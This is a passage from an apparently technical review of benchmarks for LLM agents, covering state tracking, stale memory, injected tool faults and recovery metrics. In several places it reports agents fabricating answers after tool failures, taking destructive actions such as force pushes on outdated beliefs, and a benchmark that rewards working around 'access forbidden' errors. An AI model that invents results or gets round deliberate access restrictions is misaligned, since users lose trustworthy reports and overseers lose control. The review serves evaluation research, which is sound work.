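Without the history, Qwen's success rate was 6.1 points lower and it did more than twice as much work. It could often infer what its predecessor had been doing by inspecting the edits and rerunning the tests. Notes eliminated most of the extra work, but their effect on Qwen's and Gemma's success rates was not statistically significant. Both notes and history made a clear difference for Devstral, which performed worst of the three with files alone.

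These averages include 61 points at which the bug was already fixed and the new agent only had to avoid breaking the repair. Where the work was unfinished, agents with only the files solved 13.6% to 23.6% of cases, and the best kind of added information raised this to between 23.6% and 28.2%. How much an agent loses when its context is cleared also depends on what the files contain. Half-edited code shows much of the work so far, but an Airport mean that the agent never saved is lost. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) instead keeps the history and the interruption point the same and varies the model that takes over.

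Clearing the context need not lower the success rate if the harness keeps a good record. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts each round of work with a fresh context and a list of verified facts about the task. With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. But the harness also adds a manager that chooses the next subtask and an auditor that checks the result, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't show whether clearing the context helped.

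### Whether the model or the interface lost the state

A simple way to test the interface is to run a script that issues correct commands, like those in the Linglong trials. If the script can't keep the Airport mean until the next step, the model is not at fault. If the script succeeds, the evaluator can look for the 17 in the store, in what the agent read back and in its next call. The first place the number is missing or wrong shows which step failed.

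This test is less conclusive when a model is unfamiliar with an interface. One memory system in the comparison by Luo and colleagues requires the agent to rewrite its memory at every step. Qwen3.5-4B solved no tasks with this system after the standard training, but it solved 51.8% when the training began with examples of how to use the memory. Its failure after standard training was therefore evidence of unfamiliarity with the interface, not of a general inability to keep information.

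May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, measured this effect by training separate copies of Qwen3-8B with persistent sessions and with fresh programs, then testing each copy under both. The agent had to inspect 40 to 65 items with hidden properties and choose the most valuable set under a weight limit. Each program could make at most 80 tool calls in one condition and 25 in the other. The scores show the value of the agent's choice as a share of the best possible:

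| Trained with | Tested with | Up to 80 calls | Up to 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent session | Persistent session | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent session | Fresh programs | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Fresh programs | Persistent session | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Fresh programs | Fresh programs | 0.51 | 0.26 |

An evaluator who tested only the agent trained with a persistent session would conclude that persistence helps, while testing only the other agent would suggest that it does harm. The conditions also had different instructions and examples, so the differences in results reflect the whole interface, not just whether variables persisted.

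Losing variables did more damage when the agent was allowed fewer calls. With up to 80 calls, the agent trained with a persistent session could repeat the whole inspection in one fresh program. It used 4.4 times as many tokens as in a persistent session but still scored 0.61. With 25 calls, the limit stopped the inspection partway, the variables disappeared, and the agent started again from the first items. It made an average of 681 inspections per task but saw only about 26 different items. May and colleagues found that the lower limit increased the damage similarly when they repeated the training with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

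They then restored the variables after each interruption without changing the prompt. The number of turns per task with missing-variable errors after an interruption fell from 6.2 to zero, but this recovered only 17% of the lost score (95% interval, 1% to 36%). When the agent was told which variables had survived, it started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score did not rise. The prompt still described an interface that reset the variables, and the restored variables lasted only one turn. With a fully persistent session and matching instructions, the same agent scored 0.66 under the same limit, so its near-zero score did not show that it was unable to keep track of the items.

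## Checking what the agent changed in the environment

An agent can keep every result it has produced and still fail because it is wrong about the environment. Suppose the weather task requires it to text the report from a phone whose mobile service is off, and nobody has told it so. The message won't send until the agent turns the service on. To test whether agents track such conditions, an evaluator needs an environment with the setting, a tool that can change it, and other tools that depend on it.

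### Required and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment of this kind, with 34 tools, 1,032 scenarios and a language model that plays the user. Many of the tools work like those on a phone. If mobile service is off, the message tool returns a connection error. In some scenarios the phone is also in low-battery mode, which blocks the tool that turns the service on. The agent then has to turn off low-battery mode, turn on the service, and remember to go back to the message.

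Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen during the run. The scenario with mobile service off has four:

- The settings database changes to show that mobile service is on.
- The agent searches for the contact with the right arguments.
- After both of these, the agent calls the message tool with the right arguments.
- After that, the message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

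The milestones form a dependency graph, so the agent may look up the contact before or after it switches on the service. A program rates the similarity between each turn and each milestone from 0 to 1, then matches turns to milestones to get the highest average similarity that the graph's order allows. An agent that switches on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message meets two of the four milestones and scores 0.5. Because agents get partial credit, an average score of 73 out of 100 doesn't mean that an agent completed 73% of the tasks.

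Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one scenario, the task depends on the current time, but no available tool provides it. The agent must not call the tool that computes the difference between two times, because it would have to make up one of them. If it calls that tool, it scores zero for the whole run.

These are some of the average scores from 2024:

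| Model | All scenarios | State dependency | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 84.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 19.5 | 76.8 |

On state dependency, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues attribute this to parallel calls. If an agent tries to turn on the service and send the message at the same time, the message fails because the service isn't on yet. This is a planning failure, because the agent didn't order the calls correctly. When one setting blocked another, models often lost track of the original problem, which is closer to a persistence failure. The agent's score also depends on error recovery, because it usually learns about the missing service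 from an error message.

Mistral 7B's high score for insufficient information is misleading in another way, because the model often failed to call tools when it should have and so seldom triggered a minefield.

Newer models do better overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 85.5 in tests by Sun and colleagues. But that score covers all kinds of scenario, so it doesn't show how well the model handles unstated dependencies. On *ComplexMCP*, a 2026 benchmark with over 300 interdependent tools, the best system succeeded on about 55% of tasks, compared with over 90% for people. Agents often assumed that the environment was in a clean default state without checking. ToolSandbox wouldn't reveal this habit if the error message prompted the agent to fix the setting, because its milestones don't reward checking in advance.

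### BFCL's comparison after every turn

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of tool calling. It reports that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks. The test's multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which the agent uses simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking site. Each service is a Python object that keeps its state from one user message to the next.

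*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a harness that, for each user turn, runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and a reference solution on another. The state check requires the public attributes of the two copies to match. The response check requires every result returned by the reference calls to appear, in any order, among the results the agent has received so far. For example, if the reference solution reads Airport's mean, 17, from a file, one of the agent's calls must also have returned 17. The agent must pass both checks on every turn.

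Because state carries over between turns, a mistake in one turn can cause failures in later ones. *Switchcraft* (2026) avoids this by starting each turn from the correct state and history. An agent that deletes a needed file fails only that turn, but it also gets no credit for restoring the file later. Carrying state over is therefore better for testing whether an agent keeps track of its own changes, while resetting it each turn is better for measuring how well the agent handles each request.

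The state check misses some changes. It ignores the file system's current folder, which is a private attribute, so an agent can move to the wrong folder and still pass unless a later call exposes the mistake. It also checks only the state at the end of the turn, so an agent can delete a file and recreate it without failing. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed logged runs from 11 open models and also failed any conversation with a destructive call that the reference solution didn't make. The leading model lost 14.5 points, but the ranking hardly changed. Some of those points may reflect harmless actions, because a function counted as destructive if at least one of four annotators considered it so, and this included pressing a car's brake pedal.

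A low BFCL score may also have little to do with state. In two of the four categories, one user turn lacks a necessary value or tool, and the agent should ask for it or say what is missing. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that BFCL never scores this turn. The scripted user doesn't answer questions, so an agent that asks again on the next turn instead of acting fails the conversation.

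Liu and Han compared 223 of these turns with versions of the same turns that had all the information. They recorded whether the model tried to change the environment, for example by placing an order:

| Model | BFCL score, information missing | BFCL score, complete | Acted when complete | Held back when missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 77.5% | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 57.6% | 91.5% | 63.2% |
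| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0% | 66.9% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7% | 62.9% | 97.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 52.3% | 89.7% | 66.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 39.1% | 83.4% | 78.0% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 25.8% | 83.4% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest BFCL scores but the best average of the last two columns, 80.7%. Its lead over the next few models is within the margin of error, but its decisions were clearly better than its BFCL scores suggest. It scored 34.0% across all 800 conversations. When the prompt included an instruction not to ask questions, its score in the category with missing values rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. It also tried to change the environment on 22.8% of the turns with missing values, up from 11.4%. Using its original score to measure state tracking would therefore partly measure how often it asks questions.

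### Comparing the state before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, February 2026) uses a stricter test of the final state. Its benchmark has 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The agent writes commands that call the services. The harness saves every database table before and after the run and lists the records the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task specifies the required changes and a few fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero.

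Suppose the weather office asks an agent to delete Monday's table and mark Tuesday's as final, and the agent also changes the label on a contact list:

| Record | Before | After | Difference | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | monday.csv, draft | none | Deleted | Yes |
| 2 | tuesday.csv, draft | tuesday.csv, final | Modified | Yes |
| 3 | contacts.csv, current | contacts.csv, old | Modified | No |

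The agent made both required changes, so a check of those two records alone would pass it. But Agent-Diff gives it 0 out of 2 because nothing in the task accounts for the change to record 3. If the agent had left record 3 alone, it would have scored 2 out of 2. If its only change had been to delete Monday's table, it would have scored 1 out of 2 but still failed the task.

This weighting explains why a model's score can differ from its pass rate. Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 88.1 and passed 76% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 49.3 and passed 50%, and Llama 4 Scout scored 38.0 and passed 29%. All nine models date from 2025 and most were inexpensive, so these results don't show what the strongest current models can do.

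Giving the models documentation for the relevant service raised pass rates by 7 points on average. The benefit was largest where the models were unlikely to know the service already. Box introduced a new way to organise content into "hubs" in July 2025, after the training data for most of the models ended. Documentation raised scores on hub tasks by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 on the other Box tasks. Some failures that look like poor state tracking may therefore happen because the model doesn't know which call makes the change.

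### Recovery by cause of error

Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in 4,032 runs, half of them with documentation. Their recovery rate appears to be the share of runs with a given type of error that still passed the task. A run could contain several types of error.

Agents recovered most often from execution errors, such as a badly formed request or a crashed command. With documentation, they recovered in 54.8% of runs with such an error. Documentation also raised the recovery rate by 21.3 percentage points for wrong parameters and by 20.8 for reasoning failures, which included forgetting earlier actions. Agents never recovered from choosing the wrong endpoint (the address of a particular service function) or from incomplete execution, with or without documentation.

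The zero recovery rates give limited information. With documentation, only about ten runs (0.5%) had a wrong endpoint. Incomplete execution means that the agent skipped part of the task or stopped too soon. Such runs have almost always failed, so their recovery rate is close to zero by definition.

The increases are also hard to interpret. Documentation reduced the share of runs with reasoning failures by 25.9 points, and the remaining errors may have been easier to recover from. The model that labelled the errors, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested. It was given each run's score before labelling, which may have made it more likely to report serious errors in failed runs.

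In eight of the nine models, runs in which the agent responded to an error by looking up the correct value scored higher. Runs in which it repeated the same action unchanged scored lower, also in eight of the nine. But an agent is more likely to repeat itself when a task is hard, so the repetition may not have caused the low scores.

### Stored information that has gone out of date

Rereading a file corrects an outdated copy in the context, but it doesn't help if the file is out of date. Suppose an agent has noted that all three weather stations report in Celsius, and the Hill station then switches to Fahrenheit. Hill's mean of 9 degrees Celsius arrives as 48.2, so the agent reports Hill as the warmest station. The agent stored and retrieved its note accurately, but the note became false when Hill changed units.

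*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents. In its main example, an agent has recorded that a branch (a separate line of work in a software project) is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, but the agent still tries a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. Blocking the command prevents the damage this time but leaves the false record in place for the next task.

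To see whether such cases occur in practice, they examined 100 sessions of people using coding agents. A language model found 60 possible chains that led from an outdated fact to a harmful result, and 40 remained after a check of the evidence. A session could contain more than one chain, so these 40 may have come from fewer than 40 sessions. The logs also don't prove that the outdated fact caused the failure, since the agent might have made the same mistake without it.

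Their definition of a "decision-critical" record suggests how to test for a cause. Let *P*(*T*, *S*) be the action the agent chooses for task *T* when it has retrieved records *S*, and let *S′* be the same records with one changed or removed. The changed record is decision-critical if

*P*(*T*, *S′*) ≠ *P*(*T*, *S*).

On the weather task, an evaluator could correct the note about Hill's units, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent now converts the readings. If it does, the agent was relying on the note. The evaluator has to repeat the comparison because a model can choose different actions from the same input. A correct record can also be decision-critical, so the evaluator must separately check whether the record is true and whether the action led to a bad result.

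Before an agent acts, StateWise, a system built by Peng and colleagues, finds the records that influence the proposed action and checks them by querying the environment or asking the developer. It then saves any corrections and has the agent plan again. On 150 coding cases with deliberately corrupted records, the agent with StateWise acted correctly in 93.3% and took no unsafe actions, while the ordinary agent acted correctly in 38.7%.

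The 38.7% figure is evidence that the ordinary agent often failed when its records were wrong, but it doesn't measure how often records are wrong in everyday use. StateWise also adds a final safety check and can ask the developer questions, so correcting records may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a test of state persistence should include records that were true when the agent saved them but later became false, which an agent could fail to handle even if it remembered everything perfectly.

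### What each check misses

The checks can give different verdicts on the same run of the weather task. In this table, an exact-path check requires the same tool calls as a reference solution in the same order:

| What the agent does | Final state | Required and forbidden events | Exact path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the right table but tells the office that Airport's mean is 71 | Pass | Fail only if the reply is a required event | Pass |
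| Guesses 17 without fetching Airport's readings | Pass | Fail if fetching is required | Fail |
| Fetches the stations in a different order | Pass | Pass if the order is free | Fail |
| Saves the right table but also deletes another file | Fail only if the check covers the whole state | Fail if the deletion is forbidden | Fail |
| Deletes a file and restores it exactly | Pass | Fail if the deletion is forbidden | Fail |

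A final-state check accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the correct state, but it can't grade a task whose only product is an answer. If the office asks only for Airport's mean, a correct run and one that reports 71 leave the environment in the same state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, addresses this by also grading the agent's final response in 30 of its 507 cases. BFCL's response check confirms that a tool returned 17 to the agent, but not that the agent reported 17 to the user.

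The response check can also reject a valid solution. If the reference calls a tool that returns the mean, an agent that correctly calculates 17 from the three readings itself fails, because no tool returned that number. Liu and Han found that agents also failed BFCL conversations when they wrote a value in a different notation or finished some work one turn early.

Required and forbidden events are more flexible, but the evaluator has to think of them in advance. Lu and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions to write theirs, and they see this work as an obstacle to expanding the benchmark.

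An evaluator who logs the calls can score the same run in several ways. Rezaeian and colleagues replay BFCL runs call by call to find the first step that fails. But a replay can miss a lucky guess, because an agent may fetch the readings and then ignore them. Rerunning the task with different Airport readings can expose the guess, just as changing means.csv shows whether an agent uses its saved file.

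## Injected API failures and the ways around them

When an evaluator deliberately breaks a tool, the agent's correct response depends on whether the tool returns an error message and whether repeating the call works.

### Four kinds of failure

| | Transient: clears on a retry | Permanent: does not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: error message | The weather service times out once. The agent should retry. | The service has withdrawn its Airport feed. The agent should get the readings from an archive or, if there isn't one, stop and tell the office. |
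| Silent: no error message | The service returns Hill's readings under Airport's name once. The agent should notice, then retry. | The service returns Hill's readings every time. The agent should notice, then use the archive or stop. |

An explicit failure often includes a code that suggests whether the problem is temporary or permanent. On the web, for example, code 503 means a service is temporarily unavailable, and 410 means a resource has been permanently removed. A silent failure has no such code, so an agent that notices one has to repeat the call to find out whether the problem persists.

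Retrying isn't always safe. A second request for the Airport readings does no harm, but if the message service sent the report and its confirmation got lost, a retry sends the report again. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded tool calls through several harnesses and interrupted them partway. In 200 trials where the same action was requested again after a crash, simple harnesses carried it out twice in 117. A harness that kept a lasting record of its actions and worked with a service that recognised repeated requests never repeated the action. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, count a retry after a timeout as justified only if the service guarantees to ignore duplicates or there is proof that the first call did nothing.

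In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify failure reports from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools for agents. About 91% of the failures were permanent, 8% were intermittent, meaning they come and go, and under 1% were transient. Transient failures are probably much more common in use than in these reports, because people seldom report a timeout that cleared by itself.

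### How ToolMaze builds its tasks

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests all four kinds of failure at four levels of task complexity. Its 270 simulated tools return fixed outputs.

To build a task, a language model links several tools into a dependency graph. Automatic checks reject graphs that contain loops or in which one tool's output doesn't suit the next tool. A program then lists every valid route through the graph, using groups of interchangeable tools. A model then writes the user's request. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the task stays in the benchmark only if the two graphs match.

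| Level | Way around a failure | Average calls | Average valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| 2 | A substitute for one step | 5.8 | 2 |
| 3 | A different sequence of several tools | 6.7 | 2 |
| 4 | Several such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

Each level has 100 tasks. Every task comes in one version without a failure and one for each kind of failure, so the 400 tasks give 2,000 instances.

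Each faulty version specifies in advance which tool fails and what it returns. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever the agent calls first and the others keep working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by choosing a working tool by chance. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a single retry always clears it. Most real services are less predictable. The silent faults are supposed to be recognizable by common sense, such as a temperature of −50°C in a city or a count of ten next to an empty list.

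A ToolMaze run continues for up to 25 steps, whereas the broken-tool cases of Sun and colleagues end after one action. ToolMaze can therefore test whether the agent finishes the task after choosing a sensible response.

### Success, recovery and cost

ToolMaze reports three scores. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task or, when a permanent fault leaves no route, if it stops and reports the problem. A run is exposed if the agent actually meets the fault. The first two scores are

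success rate = successful runs / all runs

recovery rate = exposed runs with a correct response / exposed runs.

The third score measures wasted effort. Let *c* be the number of tool calls the agent makes after the first faulty response, and *c*<sub>min</sub> the smallest number that would have been enough. An exposed run that fails has a cost of 1, and one that succeeds has a cost of

1 − *c*<sub>min</sub> / max(*c*, *c*<sub>min</sub>).

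The recovery cost is the sum of these costs divided by the number of all runs, including those that never met the fault.

Suppose the feed for the Airport station has closed permanently, but an archive has the same readings. The agent already has the readings for Harbour and Hill when its Airport request returns an error. It retries the feed three times, then fetches the readings from the archive, computes the means, saves the table, ranks the stations and sends the report. That is eight calls after the error, when five would have been enough. The run counts as a success and a recovery, and the share of unnecessary calls after the error is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

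Three more runs bring the total to four. In one, the agent goes straight to the archive and succeeds with a recovery cost of 0. In another, it gives up after the error, which gives a recovery cost of 1. In the last, it never asks for Airport's readings and sends an incomplete report. The success rate is 2/4, or 50%, and the recovery rate is 2/3, or 67%. The average recovery cost is (0.375 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4, or 0.34. The last run failed but still lowers this average, because the agent never encountered the fault and the run counts as 0. Over the three runs exposed to the fault, the average is 0.46.

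Averaging recovery cost over all runs, including those that never meet the fault, can make a weak model look efficient. On level 2 tasks with explicit permanent faults, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 37% of runs with a recovery cost of 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 55% with a cost of 0.40. Judging from its recovery rate, Qwen met the fault in only 62 of its 100 runs, which puts its cost over those runs at about 0.45. Recovery costs are comparable only between models that meet the faults about equally often.

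### Results by kind of failure

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and doesn't mention failures. The other warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data, adds that other combinations of tools may work, and tells the agent to stop and report if nothing does. These are success rates for five of the models, with the change from the standard prompt to the warning:

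| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 27.0% → 39.5% | 5.75% → 27.75% | 6.0% → 25.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.0% → 66.25% | 32.5% → 37.0% | 8.0% → 14.75% | 8.5% → 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% → 65.25% | 30.0% → 42.5% | 6.75% → 43.25% | 9.0% → 34.0% |
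| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68.0% → 71.25% | 34.75% → 46.75% | 12.0% → 25.5% | 9.75% → 19.75% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.25% → 48.75% | 18.75% → 24.0% | 3.25% → 9.5% | 2.25% → 6.0% |

Explicit transient faults lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 28 points without a warning, but by only 1.5 points with one. The model could evidently handle such errors but often didn't by default. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than two points even without a warning.

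Silent faults did much more damage. As in *PlanBench-XL*, the scores for silent faults don't separate noticing a failure from responding to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most when warned, but it may have had an advantage because it was one of the two models that generated the tasks.

The average for explicit permanent faults combines very different results. These are DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rates by level:

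| Level | Correct response | No fault | Fault | Fault and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop and report | 82% | 5% | 39% |
| 2 | Use a substitute for one step | 74% | 68% | 75% |
| 3 | Switch to another sequence | 74% | 38% | 41% |
| 4 | Find a way through several choices | 49% | 28% | 32% |

Replacing one step was almost as easy as doing the task with no injected fault. Switching to another sequence of steps was much harder, and the warning made little difference, which suggests that the agent had trouble finding or completing the new sequence. At level 1, the main obstacle may have been the standard prompt, which contained an instruction to complete everything and no mention that the agent could stop.

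ToolMaze also defines stopping strictly, so an agent fails if it continues with later steps after a permanent fault that leaves no route. It would fail for sending the office a report on Harbour and Hill that clearly said Airport was missing, although the office might prefer that to no report. At the other levels, the agent must find another route even when the error is "access forbidden". In real work, such an error may reflect a deliberate restriction that the agent should not get around.

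An overall score also depends on how common each kind of failure is. If half of the explicit failures are transient and half are permanent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average success rate without a warning is 51%. If almost all are permanent, as in the reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, the rate is about 35%.

### Finding another function

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025) focuses on whether agents can find another way to do a task after a function stops working. Its benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that retrieve information from them. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. For example, to find the employees who report to Payam, an agent can call one function that takes the manager's name, or it can call one function to get Payam's ID and another to list that manager's employees.

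The functions have meaningless names, such as function_987, so the agent has to search their descriptions. The first time the agent calls a function that could lead to the answer, the harness disables that function for the rest of the run and returns an error message saying that it is unavailable and telling the agent to try another. Because the message is this explicit, the results may not carry over to vaguer ones. A program compares the agent's final answer with the correct one.

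| Model | No failure | First correct function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model lost between 36% and 45% of its original accuracy. These models are now old, but their errors are still informative. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. When the context listed only the three functions relevant to the question, so the agent didn't have to search, Qwen2.5 72B lost little accuracy after a failure. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding another function, and less in recognizing that the first one has failed.

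The drop may also exaggerate the effect of the failure itself. An agent probably first calls the function that is easiest to find, so disabling it leaves the harder route. The number of calls doesn't explain the difficulty, because routes with several calls were generally no harder than routes with one. A useful control would remove the same function before the run starts. On the weather task, this would compare an agent whose Airport feed fails with one that had only the archive from the beginning. If both did equally badly, the difficulty would be in using the archive.

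### Giving up, and admitting it

Wang and colleagues also gave agents only irrelevant functions, so the right response was to give up. Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen2.5 usually continued until it ran out of turns. But the number of turns doesn't measure what an agent tells the user when it stops, which matters because an agent that invents an answer does more harm than one that admits it has none.

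Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault, always leaving another way to finish the task, and sorted the results into correct answers, fabricated answers and honest failures, which included runs with no answer. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers at similar rates (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Haiku in 19.0%, a difference that a recovery rate alone would not show.

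The results also depended on the kind of error. When the operating system denied permission to use a file or other resource, the four agents tested found the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. When a tool reported that something did not exist, they answered correctly in 58.6% of runs. Both faults were permanent, so permanence alone doesn't predict how an agent will respond.

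When a call couldn't succeed, agents that repeated it three or more times were correct in 10.9% of runs, compared with 45.1% for those that repeated it at most once. The repetition may not have caused the poor results, since an agent that immediately sees another route has no reason to keep trying. Frequent retrying also doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), both the most accurate model and weaker ones such as GPT-4o often retried after their first failed call.

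### Whether recovery is a distinct capability

Zhu and colleagues conclude from ToolMaze that recovery is a distinct capability that larger models do not acquire automatically. They fitted straight lines to the scores of six open models against the logarithm of model size. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the average recovery rate by 4.88, so success rose 3.66 times as fast.

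The six models come from four developers and differ in training as well as size, so they are too few to isolate the effect of size. Two of them, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B, belong to the same family. The second is more than ten times as large, but with the standard prompt the two had nearly the same success rate without faults (41.5% and 42.0%) and nearly the same average recovery rate (29.5% and 29.6%). Much of the 17.85-point rise therefore probably reflects differences between families.

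Low scores also reduce the slope of recovery against model size. Half of the fault types are silent, and all six models recovered from only about 5% to 12% of these faults with the standard prompt. If recovery from silent faults did not improve with size, an average rise of 4.88 points would mean that recovery from explicit faults rose by 9.76 points. Larger models would then be considerably better at recovering from explicit faults.

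The recovery rate also partly measures planning. On level 3 tasks with explicit permanent faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 23 recoveries and 23 successes in 100 runs, so the recovery rate adds no information to the success rate. *SecondChance* (2026) provides more direct evidence, as its best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan. Poor planning therefore explains some of the failures to recover, but most remained even with the plan.

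The case for treating error recovery as a distinct capability is stronger when faults change how models rank. On ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro without faults, but DeepSeek did better under every kind of fault with the standard prompt. Sonnet also recovered from only 60% of explicit transient faults, compared with 75% for Qwen3.5-35B, a much less successful model overall. But with a warning, Sonnet recovered from 91% and Qwen from 81%, so Qwen's lead without the warning looks more like a difference in default behaviour than in ability.

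*SecondChance* also found that agents can succeed without recovering. In AppWorld, 40 of 84 runs that passed the task's check had left the original error in place. *UndoBench* (2026) calls competence and recovery "distinct dimensions" because agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without a fault but recovered in only 46.7% of the matching trials with one. That comparison is weaker evidence that the two are distinct, because a fault makes a task harder even if the same ability determines both scores.

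Other evidence about model size varies in quality. Iannillo and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20B with gpt-oss-120B and found no difference in how much of their fault-free scores the models kept under faults. But the confidence interval was wide, and the models performed about equally well without faults, so the comparison can't show whether recovery improves more slowly with size than ordinary success does. In *SecondChance*, two models with 31 and 35 billion parameters completed more recoveries with a plan than three larger open models, but the models also came from different families.

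*Hell or High Water* provides the best evidence on model size, having tested four sizes of Qwen2.5. Larger models were generally more accurate, but they did not lose less accuracy when a function was disabled. The test depends heavily on searching for functions, so it is weak evidence on whether larger models are better at retrying or stopping. Together, these results support measuring recovery separately, because success on tasks without injected failures predicts it poorly. They don't establish that recovery is a single capability, since a warning almost eliminated Sonnet's losses from explicit transient errors but barely helped DeepSeek find a new sequence of tools.

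### Recovery as regret

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a single number for recovery. Their measure, first published in January 2026, is called Expected Recovery Regret (ERR). It compares the loss an agent accumulates with the loss of the best possible agent under the same faults:

ERR = average loss of the agent − average loss of the best possible agent.

Each step adds up to 0.5 to the loss for the tokens (units of text) it uses, plus 1 if it ends in an unresolved failure. Each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so a failure ten steps later counts only 35% as much, although an error at the end of a report is no less of a problem for the office.

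Nobody knows how the best possible agent would behave, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu predict ERR from an efficiency score:

efficiency = success rate / (1 + 0.5*C*)

predicted ERR = (1 − efficiency) / (1 − 0.9).

Here *C* is the number of tokens a run used, as a share of the most used in any observed run. If the agent that retried the dead Airport feed three times had a *C* of 0.4, its efficiency would be 1/1.2, or 0.83, and its predicted ERR would be about 1.7. A run that fails has an efficiency of 0 and a predicted ERR of 10.

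This measure penalizes waste less than ToolMaze does. A successful run always has an efficiency of at least 0.67, however wasteful it is, whereas its ToolMaze cost can approach 1. The formula's success rate also covers all runs, including those with no failure, so it doesn't isolate recovery from the rest of the task.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu report that the prediction fits closely. For a model without a recovery method, the predicted ERR was 6.88 and the observed ERR was 7.17. For the best of four recovery methods, the values were 1.86 and 1.87. They call this relationship a law, but the observed values are questionable because they used the best method tested on each benchmark and model in place of the best possible agent. A method that was best on every benchmark and model would then have an ERR of zero, so it is unclear why the best one in their comparison has an ERR of 1.87.

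They acknowledge that this choice of reference may explain part of the close fit, and that they tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. ToolMaze's scores are easier to check when comparing agents, because an evaluator can recompute them by counting runs and tool calls.

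## Noticing a failure, changing course and recovering

To recover from a failure, an agent has to notice the problem, choose a suitable next action and still finish the task. Suppose the agent asks for Airport's readings and the weather service returns Hill's, which are 8, 9 and 10 degrees. One agent reports Airport's mean as 9 without noticing the error. Another notes that Airport and Hill have identical readings but uses them anyway. A third requests Airport's readings again, gets the right ones, and then saves the old mean by mistake. A recovery rate counts all three runs as failures, but a better way to detect wrong values would help only the first agent.

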